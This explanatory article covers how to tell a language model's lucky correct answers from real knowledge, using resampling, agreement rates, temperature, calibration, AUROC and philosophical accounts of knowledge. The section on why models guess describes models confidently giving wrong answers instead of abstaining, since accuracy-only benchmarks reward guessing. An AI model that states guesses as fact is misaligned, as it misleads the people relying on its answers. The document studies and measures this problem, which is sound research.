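# Telling lucky guesses from knowledge in language models with sampling consistency and confidence signals

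## Why one correct answer does not show that a model knows

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and it answers a question by writing out such predictions. Chance plays a part in this process, so a model may give different answers to the same question. Some correct answers are therefore lucky guesses, meaning that the model had no reliable basis for giving them. What counts as a reliable basis is open to dispute, and philosophers have argued about luck and knowledge for decades.

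Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that, given identical instructions each time, sometimes named the drug's target as G12C and sometimes as G12D, a different mutation of the same protein. Someone who asked only once and got G12C would have had a correct answer but no sign that the next one might be different. Farquhar and colleagues call answers "confabulations" when they are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details of the sampling. A lucky guess comes from the same arbitrary process but happens to be correct.

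A model can give a different answer each time it is asked the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. If one had been right by chance, a grader who saw only that answer would have concluded that the model knew the date.

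### From probabilities to an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. The software adds one of these tokens to the text, and the model computes again. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so each question has a probability distribution over complete answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) treats language models this way. A sample is one answer drawn at random from the distribution for a question.

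Temperature controls how much randomness enters each draw. At temperature 1, the software draws from the probabilities as the model computed them. At any other positive temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 0.5, the software squares these and rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the leading token approaches one. At zero, the model takes the most probable token at each step, and the result is called the greedy answer.

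Asking a model again at temperature zero does not show whether its first answer was a lucky guess. Apart from small hardware effects, the model will return the same answer every time, even if the leading token had a probability of 0.31 and the next had 0.30. Low but non-zero temperatures have a milder form of the same problem, and researchers do not agree on a setting. Nakkiran and colleagues sample at temperature 1. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, use 1.0 for one model and 0.6 for two others, following the developers' recommendations. Agreement rates are therefore hard to interpret unless the temperature is also reported.

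How far the probabilities can be trusted also depends on whether the model is a base model or a post-trained one. A base model has been trained only to predict text. A post-trained model is a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions or earn rewards. The familiar chatbots are all post-trained.

### How much of a test score is luck

Examiners have a classical correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests. Assume that a test-taker knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest, with a chance c of hitting the right one. Accuracy a is then K + (1 − K)c, and rearranging gives

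K = (a − c) / (1 − c).

If a test-taker scores 70% on questions with four options, the share they know, K, is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 60%. Out of 100 questions, the test-taker knows 60, guesses at the other 40 and gets 10 of those right. So 10 of the 70 correct answers, or one in seven, are lucky guesses.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) applies the formula to language models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions with four options each, Qwen3-32B scored 69.5% with its reasoning mode on, and the formula estimates that about 15% of its correct answers were lucky. Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6% on the same test, which gives a K of only 18.1% and a lucky share of 53.0%. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, Gemma scored 73.3%, and its lucky share drops to about 4%. So even for the same model, how strongly a correct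 answer indicates knowledge can depend on the test.

These estimates rest on the strong assumption that a guesser is equally likely to pick any option. A test-taker who can rule out two of the four options guesses right half the time. The same 70% accuracy then implies 40% knowledge, and luck accounts for three correct answers in seven. If tempting wrong options mean that only one guess in ten succeeds, the implied knowledge rises to 67% and luck accounts for less than 5% of the correct answers. Language models also favor some options for reasons unrelated to content. Althoubi cites an experiment in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29, so many of the votes had depended on an option's position.

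Even where the assumption holds, the correction gives only a total and doesn't identify which answers were lucky. It is hard to apply to open questions, because the chance of a lucky guess may be unknown. A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, but nobody knows how often a model would correctly guess the country where a minor treaty was signed, since a few large countries will account for most of its guesses.

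Repeating the question tests for guessing more directly. A test-taker guessing evenly among five options would get the same question right ten times in a row about once in ten million attempts. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) gives the same probability, 0.0000001. Ten correct answers out of ten therefore rule out guessing evenly, though a fixed preference for one option would produce the same result if that option were correct. Real models can fall well short of ten out of ten. *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids* (2025) reports a test in which several chatbots answered questions from the Japanese licensing examination for dietitians in ten separate sessions. Average scores were often similar across sessions, but the questions answered correctly changed. Bing-Precise gave the most correct answers overall but got only 10% of the questions right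 in all ten sessions.

Models answer short trivia questions much more consistently. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5 for each question from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models gave a mix of correct and incorrect answers to only 3% to 5% of questions, and were always right or always wrong on the rest. Among questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly at least once, about 5% had mixed answers on TriviaQA (quiz questions) and about 13% on Natural Questions (real search queries). The low temperature probably hides some instability, because a 70/30 split between two single-token answers at temperature 1 becomes roughly 84/16 at 0.5. These results differ so much from those on the dietitian exam that quoting any general rate of lucky answers would be unwise.

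Changing the answer options is a harsher test than repeating the question. In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) made 26 altered versions of each question in a medical licensing test by shuffling, removing or replacing wrong options. GPT-4o failed at least one version of about 14% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Some of that 14% may reflect occasional errors rather than lucky guesses, because each question gave the model 26 chances to make a mistake. Even a model that knew every answer would fail at least one version of about 12% of the questions if it had an independent 1-in-200 chance of error each time.

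### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Lucky guesses would be rarer if models declined to answer when they had little basis for an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the usual scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Developers select models and training methods partly by such scores, which helps the guessing persist. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 50%, and a three-point penalty would raise that threshold to 75%.

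OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a comparison on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first. It attempted 51 more questions per hundred than the other model but got only two more right. Such a small gain from so many extra answers is what one would expect from guessing. However, the two-point difference does not measure luck, because the models have different knowledge.

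In an experiment in the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each SimpleQA question twice, and kept the first answer only when the same model judged the pair consistent. This reduced the number of both wrong and correct answers for every model. Some of the lost correct answers were presumably lucky guesses that the model did not repeat, and others were known answers that the check rejected by mistake. Both kinds of loss lower accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy cannot tell them apart.

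### The signals, and two ways of scoring them

Several measurements might identify individual lucky answers. The simplest is the agreement rate, the share of samples that give the same answer as the one being checked. Researchers often group samples that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", into semantic clusters and compute semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the samples spread over those clusters. Token probability, the probability the model assigns to a word or word piece as it writes it, needs no extra samples. Verbalized confidence is the model's statement, in words or a number, of how likely its answer is to be right. Paraphrase stability is the share of equivalent wordings of a question that receive the same answer.

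Calibration, one of the two main ways researchers judge such signals, is the match between a model's stated or measured confidence and how often its answers are correct. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 80 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, reports a test in which models answered the same question 100 times at temperature 1, and the frequency of the most common answer was compared with its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency in all the models, and in OpenAI's o1-preview the two roughly matched. But calibration describes a group of answers. Among 100 answers given with a well-calibrated 30% confidence, 30 will be right, and those 30 may well be lucky guesses even though the confidence figure is accurate.

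A signal can also be perfectly calibrated without separating correct answers from wrong ones. On a test with 70% accuracy, a signal of 70% on every question is calibrated, but it gives correct and wrong answers the same score. AUROC measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose three correct answers have confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers have 0.6 and 0.3. There are six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and the correct answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

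Now suppose that the correct answer scored at 0.8 was a lucky guess and the model knew the other two. One known answer scores above the lucky one and one below it, so the AUROC for separating known answers from lucky ones is 0.5. The same scores that separate right answers from wrong ones well are, in this tiny example, no better than chance at identifying the lucky guess.

A signal can also be better at separating known answers from lucky ones than right answers from wrong ones. For the test-taker with 70% accuracy on four options, an ideal signal would rank everything known above everything guessed. Its AUROC would be 1 for known against lucky answers, but at most 0.93 for right against wrong, because one correct answer in seven is a guess and the signal can't tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Althoubi derives this ceiling in general form as K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a, where K is the share of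 questions the model knows, a is its accuracy, and c is the chance that a guess is right. In the main text, Althoubi attributes the ceiling to lucky guesses looking the same as knowledge, which would make them impossible to detect, but the derivation needs only the weaker claim that lucky guesses look the same as unlucky ones. For Gemma-3-12B on GPQA-Diamond, the ceiling is 0.735, and agreement among the model's samples reached 0.605. Part of that poor score is due to the test, on which more than half the model's correct answers were lucky guesses.

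Answer keys record only whether an answer is right, so testing whether a signal detects lucky guesses requires separate evidence of what the model knew. Most published AUROC figures for consistency and confidence signals therefore measure how well the signals separate right answers from wrong ones.

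## Choosing a working definition of knowing

Answer keys don't show which correct answers were lucky guesses. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that methods for assessing a model's knowledge are hard to evaluate because nobody has the ground truth about what the model knows. So anyone who wants to flag lucky guesses must first decide what counts as knowing. The same set of answers can contain many lucky guesses under one definition and hardly any under another.

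In one everyday sense, knowing something only requires getting it right. If someone asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, we would naturally count everyone who wrote "Vienna", whatever their reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) attributes this example to John Hawthorne and calls the sense "lightweight". Accuracy scores measure lightweight knowledge. Lucky guesses also count as knowledge in this sense, so telling the two apart requires a stronger definition.

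### Gettier, sensitivity and safety

A common starting point is to define knowledge as justified true belief, which requires that the claim is true, the person believes it, and the person has good reason to believe it. The last condition excludes someone who calls a coin toss correctly on no basis. But Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that a belief can meet all three conditions and still be true only by luck. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job they both applied for, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His conclusion is true and he has good reason to believe it, but he does not know that it is true.

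A language model could be right in the same way. Suppose two politicians share a name, both were born in Ohio, and the model has learned about only one of them. When a user asks where the other was born, the model may answer "Ohio" every time. The answer is correct and consistent, but it rests on text about the wrong person.

Robert Nozick proposed that knowledge must track the truth. Oxford Bibliographies' *Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* (2020) gives his conditions for knowing a claim p: p is true, the person believes p, the person would not believe p if it were false, and the person would believe p if it were true. Philosophers call the third condition "sensitivity". The eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave an example of a belief that fails it. A traveler sees a mirage and believes there is water ahead, and there happens to be water under a rock at that spot. The traveler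 would have believed the same thing even if the spot had been dry, so the belief was not sensitive.

Most philosophers now reject sensitivity as a requirement. A man who can see his hands knows that he has hands. But his belief that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon is insensitive, because he would still hold it if he were one. The condition therefore implies that he knows he has hands but does not know that he is not such a victim, and few people accept that combination. The condition also has no use in mathematics, because there is no possible situation in which 7 × 8 is not 56.

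Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard replaced sensitivity with safety, which requires, roughly, that the person could not easily have been wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's stopped clock. Someone looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and correctly concludes that it is noon. If they had looked a few minutes earlier or later, they would have formed a false belief, so their true belief was not safe. Sosa's version allows no false belief in any nearby case where the person forms the belief in the same way. Pritchard's allows none in the very close cases but a few in cases somewhat further off.

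### What resampling and rewording test

Resampling changes only the random draws, not the fact, the model or the question, so it cannot test sensitivity. To find out what a model would have answered if sotorasib had a different target, someone would have to rewrite the medical literature and retrain the model. Resampling comes closer to testing Nozick's other condition, that the person would believe the claim if it were true. The model that sometimes named G12C as the target and sometimes G12D fails that condition, because G12C was the right answer every time.

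Safety has to cover the other answers the model could easily have given, as well as the one it gave. Sotorasib targets G12C whichever answer is sampled, so the model is right whenever it answers "G12C". If safety concerns only that claim, the answer is trivially safe, however rarely the model gives it. Mathematical truths raise the same problem, and Pritchard deals with it by also requiring that the same method not lead to a different, false belief in nearby cases. Resampling tests this broader requirement, and rewording the question extends the test to cases where someone asked for the same fact in other words.

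Neither procedure specifies which cases count as nearby, and philosophers admit that the term is vague. For a language model, the checker partly decides this by choosing a temperature and a set of rewordings. A higher temperature brings in answers that a lower one would almost never produce, and an odd enough wording can make an otherwise reliable model fail. The philosopher Juan Comesaña describes a comparable case in which Judy gives party guests correct directions but would have misdirected anyone who looked like a man named Michael. One guest nearly came in a realistic Michael costume. Comesaña holds that this guest knows where the party is, even though he could easily have ended up with a false belief. A checker who agrees should not treat one failure on a strange wording as proof that the original answer was lucky.

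Both procedures also fail to check whether the answer has a suitable source. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) compares two ways of arriving at the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A calibrated laboratory test can produce it, with logs and standards that would expose an error, while a model working only from text can produce it because such numbers are common in lab reports. The model's sentence may be true, but the way the model produced it gives little support for it. If 3.2 were by far the most typical figure, the model might also repeat it in every sample.

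Sosa's later work addresses this gap by comparing knowledge to archery, where a good shot has to hit the target because of the archer's skill. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies the comparison to models that recommended compiler settings to speed up programs. Only 41% of the models' explanations matched the measurements, but their recommendations succeeded 31 percentage points more often. In one case the recommended change did speed up the program, though not by reducing memory delays as the model had predicted. Chacón Sartori calls this luck, but that may be too harsh, because the same paper suggests that the models had learned useful rules of thumb in training. If so, the advice had a reasonable basis and only the explanation was wrong.

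### Accounts of knowledge applied to models

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turns five philosophical accounts of knowledge into conditions on a language model. One requires a true belief that fits with everything else the model believes. Another requires a true belief with a justification, such as sound reasoning or a training document that states the fact. A third requires that the model reach the belief only because it aims at truth, which the paper calls intellectual virtue. A fourth, more practical account requires that the belief lead to other correct and relevant predictions. The last treats knowledge as a basic state that can't be analyzed further. The most extreme form of this account would count whatever a model outputs as knowledge, so Fierro and colleagues advise against using it.

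They tested several of these definitions on the claim that platypuses are mammals, using greedy answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. These answers are inconsistent, so the model fails the definition that requires fully coherent beliefs. It passes the one that requires justification, because it could list the mammalian features of platypuses and explain the exception. It also passes the practical definition, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals. A person who knows what a platypus is might give the same four answers, which suggests that full coherence is too strict for everyday checking.

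Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 62% agreed with the virtue account and 47% with the justification account, while 57% of the computer scientists agreed with each. These two accounts were the most popular, but they are also the hardest to test because they depend on how the model arrived at its answer, which resampling doesn't measure directly. When asked whether language models know anything at present, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly.

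In these definitions, a model believes a claim if it assigns the claim high confidence compared with the alternatives. Colin Radford's example of a quiz contestant named Albert challenges the requirement that knowledge include belief. Albert thinks he is guessing when he says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, but he gets most of his other history questions right too, apparently because he once learned the material. Radford concludes that Albert knows the date without believing it. Other philosophers reply that he does believe it without realizing, or that he is too unsure to know. If Radford is right, a checker who treats low-confidence answers as lucky guesses will sometimes discard knowledge.

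### Counting correct answers

Researchers usually replace these accounts with a rule about how many tries must succeed. The table gives the chance of passing each of three such rules in ten independent tries, depending on how likely the model is to be right on each try. Separate samples from the same prompt count as independent tries.

| Chance of being right on each try | Right at least once | Right in at least 6 of 10 | Right in all 10 |
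|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 25% | 94% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 90% |

If "knowing" means being right at least once, lucky guesses can count as knowledge. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has a 40% chance of being right at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40) and a 79% chance in 30. A checker who samples more to be careful will therefore credit the same model with more knowledge. This problem also arises when researchers credit a model with knowing a fact because it answered one of several wordings correctly.

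Requiring every try to succeed has the opposite fault. A model that is right 95% of the time gets ten out of ten tries right only 60% of the time, and 30 out of 30 only 21% of the time. Requiring a majority is more stable, since extra tries mostly make it clearer whether the chance of success is above one half. But it still counts a guess as knowledge whenever the model's most common guess happens to be right. Sosa's version of safety roughly corresponds to the strict rule, while Pritchard's would allow a few errors under unusual wordings.

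Gekhman and colleagues used a finer scale in their 2024 study. They asked PaLM 2-S, a base model, questions about facts from Wikidata, using ten prompts, each with four different worked examples. For each prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. They sorted the questions into four categories. The last column of the table shows how often the model answered test questions from each category correctly after further training on a natural mix of such facts.

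| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | not used | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | not used | 23% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 36% | 1.8% |

The training and test questions did not overlap, so the accuracy figures are a useful outside check on the categories. They support the order of the scale, but WeaklyKnown is much closer in accuracy to Unknown than to MaybeKnown. Gekhman and colleagues still count it as a form of knowledge because, they reason, a model that sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact.

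That inference is doubtful. One of their WeaklyKnown questions asks what kind of work Scott McGrew does. The greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", and the samples included "musician" and, correctly, "journalist". All of these are common occupations for people with some public profile, so the model may have known nothing about McGrew. Even a guess that is right 1% of the time has an 80% chance of being right at least once in 160 samples.

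The generous rule suited the study's purpose. Gekhman and colleagues wanted to find out what happens when developers train a model on facts that are new to it, so they needed to be confident that the Unknown facts really were unknown. When they used fewer than ten prompts, the model later answered more of the Unknown questions correctly, which made the category less reliable. Someone looking for lucky guesses needs to be confident instead that the facts labeled as known really are known, so HighlyKnown is the more useful category for them. Assigning the categories requires the correct answers, so they can help in building a test set but cannot flag an answer whose correctness nobody has checked.

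### When the possible answers are easy to guess

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, showed how much of a model's score under an at-least-once rule can come from guessing. Other researchers had reported that the very small model Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of the problems in the MATH benchmark with one attempt but 57% with 10,000. Yona and colleagues suspected that many of the answers were common ones, such as small whole numbers, which a model would eventually hit. An alternative interpretation was that small models had abilities that only repeated sampling could reveal.

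To test this, they built a guesser that ignores the problem and submits the k most frequent answers in the benchmark's training set. They compared its coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k attempts, with that of models sampled up to 1,000 times. A mixed strategy took a few answers from the model and used the most frequent training-set answers for the remaining attempts. They used 128 problems from MATH and 128 factual questions from EntityQuestions, which Gekhman and colleagues also used.

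On MATH, 1,000 samples from Llama-3-70B covered 97% of the problems, while the list alone covered 73%. Ten samples from the model followed by 990 answers from the list covered 91%, which closed three-quarters of the gap. Every Pythia model did worse than the list. With enough attempts, the list also covered more of the factual questions than the models did, because some types of question have few possible answers.

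The comparison favors the list in some ways. It never repeats an answer, while a model often does, and it draws on answer frequencies that the model may not have learned. Its success doesn't prove that any particular correct answer from a model was a guess. To check for guessing, Yona and colleagues read ten solutions from Pythia-12B that ended in the correct answer, and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine of them. One solution to a problem about two cyclists made up a riding time, set up a meaningless equation and still arrived at the correct distance of 5 miles. Ten solutions from one weak model provide little evidence about stronger models, but unlike the coverage figures alone, they are direct evidence of luck.

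### Two states or many degrees

Yona and colleagues concluded that a model either knows an answer or can't do much better than informed guessing. The classical correction for guessing is based on the same two-state view. On this view, every correct answer is either known or lucky, and a signal such as the agreement rate is evidence of which.

The alternative is a graded view, in which the model's probability of answering a question correctly can be anything from zero to one. A correct answer that the model gives 30% of the time is then luckier than one it gives 80% of the time, but there is no natural line between luck and knowledge.

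The two views can imply the same accuracy but different results when the model is resampled. Suppose a model scores 70% on 100 questions. On the two-state view, it might know 60 of the answers and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40. On an extreme version of the graded view, it might have a 70% chance on every question. If the model answers again, about 89% of its correct answers would be correct a second time in the two-state case, but only 70% in the graded case. Over ten tries, the two-state model would be right every time on about 60 questions, and the graded model on about three.

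Real results fall somewhere between two distinct states and a graded scale. Simhi and colleagues found few trivia questions with mixed answers, which suggests two states. In the study of PaLM 2-S, 40% of the questions were MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown, which suggests a more graded picture. Part of the difference comes from the method, since 170 answers across ten prompts will show far more variation than six answers per question. The result from *Keep Guessing?* fits either view. A model with a 20% chance of being right on each try has an 89% chance of being right at least once in ten samples, so the usefulness of the first ten samples doesn't show that the model knew the answers in any strong sense.

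The graded view seems closer to the truth, but it makes "lucky" harder to define. A model can have some basis for an answer even when its probability of success is low. Someone who gives the right birthday 30% of the time is right about 110 times as often as a blind guesser and must have some information. On a four-option question, a 30% success rate is barely above chance. A checker therefore needs to compare the model's success rate both with certainty and with what guessing would achieve.

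In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) propose a graded measure that does not rely on any single answer. For each question, they pair correct answers with plausible wrong ones and define knowledge as the share of pairs in which the model scores the correct answer higher. They developed the measure to look for hidden knowledge, but a high score does not guarantee that users see a correct answer. If the only correct answer ranks second among 20 candidates, it scores higher in 18 of its 19 pairs, or about 95%, even though the model prefers a wrong answer.

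The cutoff for knowing may also depend on the stakes. Jason Stanley describes a woman named Hannah who remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. When nothing depends on it, she says she knows the bank will be open this Saturday. When she has an urgent bill to pay, she says she doesn't know, though her evidence is the same. Some philosophers conclude that the stakes affect whether a person knows something, but others disagree. A checker can raise the cutoff when the stakes are higher without settling that debate. Six matching answers out of ten may be enough for a pub quiz, while a drug dose calls for near-perfect agreement across several wordings of the question and a source that someone has read.

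## Asking again and counting how often the answer returns

The most direct check for a lucky guess is to ask the question several more times and count how often the same answer comes back. This requires no answer key or access to the model's internals. But the count measures only how consistently the model gives an answer, and what that implies about its knowledge depends on the number of samples, the temperature and the kind of model.

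### The procedure

Suppose a model says that a bridge opened in 1887, and someone wants to check that answer. They should start with exactly the same prompt, including any instructions or worked examples that came before the question.

They should ask each time in a fresh conversation. In the same conversation, the model's first answer becomes part of the text it continues from, so the second answer is not an independent draw. The model may repeat "1887" because it is already in the conversation, or drop it because a repeated question often means that the first answer was wrong. A service may also return a saved response instead of generating a new one, and ten copies of a saved response count as only one sample. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* avoids closed commercial services partly because they may contain undisclosed caches.

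The next step is to compare each new sample with the answer being checked. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but free text requires grouping answers by meaning. The checker should decide beforehand how to count refusals and vague replies such as "the late 1880s". Counting them as non-matches makes sense if the goal is to measure how often a user would have received "1887".

Only the new samples should count towards the agreement rate. Including the original answer, which always matches itself, would turn zero matches in five into one in six.

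Methods that compare several samples typically draw five or ten, according to *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026). The compute required grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. Another drawback, according to *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), is that a score computed from many samples describes the whole set and not any one answer. The agreement rate largely avoids this problem. If seven of ten samples give 1887 and three give 1889, a measure of overall spread assigns the question one score, whereas the agreement rate is 70% for 1887 and 30% for 1889.

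If the checker knows that 1887 is correct, the agreement rate estimates how often the model gets this question right. On the graded view of knowledge, the checker needs this estimate to identify lucky answers, and it requires no assumption about calibration. If nobody has verified the date, the checker must also ask whether frequent answers tend to be correct.

### Voting picks an answer but does not grade one

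Majority voting also starts with repeated sampling. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it for language models as "self-consistency" in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. They sampled 40 solutions per question and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%.

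In one problem, a cyclist stopped 20 miles into a 60-mile trip and again 15 miles before the end. The greedy solution left out the last 15 miles and put the stops 40 miles apart. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25 miles, through different reasoning. Wang and colleagues reasoned that correct solutions tend to arrive at the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones.

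A vote can pick the correct answer even when the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are diverse. If the other 70% is split evenly among 14 wrong answers, each appears 5% of the time, and the correct answer will win a vote of 40 samples about 99% of the time. Individual answers are still unreliable, because someone who asks once and gets the correct answer has a 70% chance of getting a different one on the next try.

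Wang and colleagues found that the winning answer's share of the vote was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and they suggested treating a low share as a sign of low confidence. This suggests that the share can help separate right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't show that correct answers with low shares were lucky. A model may know how to solve a problem and still make frequent arithmetic mistakes.

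Agreement on a final answer can also hide faulty reasoning. In another example from the paper, two solutions correctly concluded that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but Wang and colleagues note that the population figures in one of them were not quite right. Voting discards the reasoning, so these errors don't affect the count.

### What a few samples can establish

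If a model gives an answer with probability p, the chance that all n samples match it is pⁿ. An answer that the model gives half the time will fill all five samples about 3% of the time, and one that it gives 80% of the time will do so about 33% of the time. Five matches out of five are therefore good evidence against a rate of 50% but weak evidence against a rate of 80%.

Statisticians express this with a lower confidence bound. If all n sampled answers match, the one-sided 95% bound on the probability p of a match is the value at which pⁿ equals 0.05.

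| Samples, all matching | 95% lower bound on the true rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 33% |
| 10 | 74% | 11% |
| 20 | 86% | 1.2% |
| 30 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 59 | 95% | under 0.01% |

Ten matches in ten therefore give a bound of about 74%. If the true rate were lower than that, ten straight matches would occur less than 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the true rate is above 74%. The number of unreliable answers that pass the test also depends on how common they are. If 20 of 100 correct answers each have a true rate of 80%, then on average between six and seven of those 20 will match five times out of five.

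Mixed results are harder to interpret. If three of five samples match, the two-sided 95% interval for the true match rate runs from about 15% to 95%. With seven matches in ten, the interval is still 35% to 93%, and with 70 in 100 it is 60% to 79%. Ten samples are often enough to tell a very steady answer from a very unsteady one, but not to tell an answer that returns 60% of the time from one that returns 80% of the time.

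An answer may never return even if it isn't rare. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) gives the rule that with n samples, any success rate below 1/n will probably look like zero. This is too strong for rates just below 1/n, since with ten samples an answer with a true rate of 10% appears at least once 65% of the time. But the general point holds, because zero matches in ten rule out only true rates above about 26% at the same one-sided 95% level. To measure very low success rates, the study drew at least 16,384 samples per problem.

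Sampling error also affects claims about whole tests. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) describes a test of 230 questions about doses of over-the-counter medicines, with five responses to each question. It reports consistency separately from accuracy. To compute confidence intervals for accuracy, the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, keeping each question's five responses together. Treating all 1,150 responses as independent would have made the intervals too narrow, because a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again.

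### Choosing a temperature

Temperature can greatly change the agreement rate without changing what the model has learned. If two single-token answers have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, the first answer's share rises to 79% at 0.3 and 98% at 0.1. The chance of getting that answer five times out of five rises from 8% at temperature 1 to 32% at 0.3 and 92% at 0.1.

Raising the temperature also has limits. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) notes that temperature can only flatten or sharpen the model's existing probability distribution. If the model assigns a wrong answer much more probability than the right one, sampling at a higher temperature will produce more alternatives but won't make the right answer the most likely.

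Wang and colleagues found that majority voting improved accuracy across a range of temperatures. That result doesn't apply to agreement rates. A vote depends only on which answer is most common, and that answer can stay the same while its share falls from 98% to 60%.

There are two reasonable temperatures for resampling. Using the temperature that produced the original answer estimates what a user would see on asking again. Sampling at temperature 1 shows how the model's own probabilities are spread, and it is also the usual default for commercial interfaces, according to *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025).

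A checker who wants the agreement rate to match the chance of being right can instead fit the temperature to questions with known answers. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. They drew ten samples per question from three post-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and used the share of samples in the largest semantic cluster as one measure of confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.158 at the better of two common fixed temperatures and 0.057 at the fitted one. The AUROC for right against wrong answers rose only from 0.737 to 0.746, so fitting the temperature mostly corrected the scale of the confidence scores and did little to change how the answers ranked. It also took about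 60,000 training questions per dataset, which few checkers will have.

Lamb and colleagues also varied the number of samples from 5 to 25. AUROC hardly changed, while calibration improved up to about ten samples and then leveled off. This is probably partly because the leading answer's share in a small sample is, on average, higher than its true rate. If two answers each have a true rate of 50%, the leading one's share averages 69% after five samples and 62% after ten. Choosing an answer first and then measuring its share in new samples avoids this bias.

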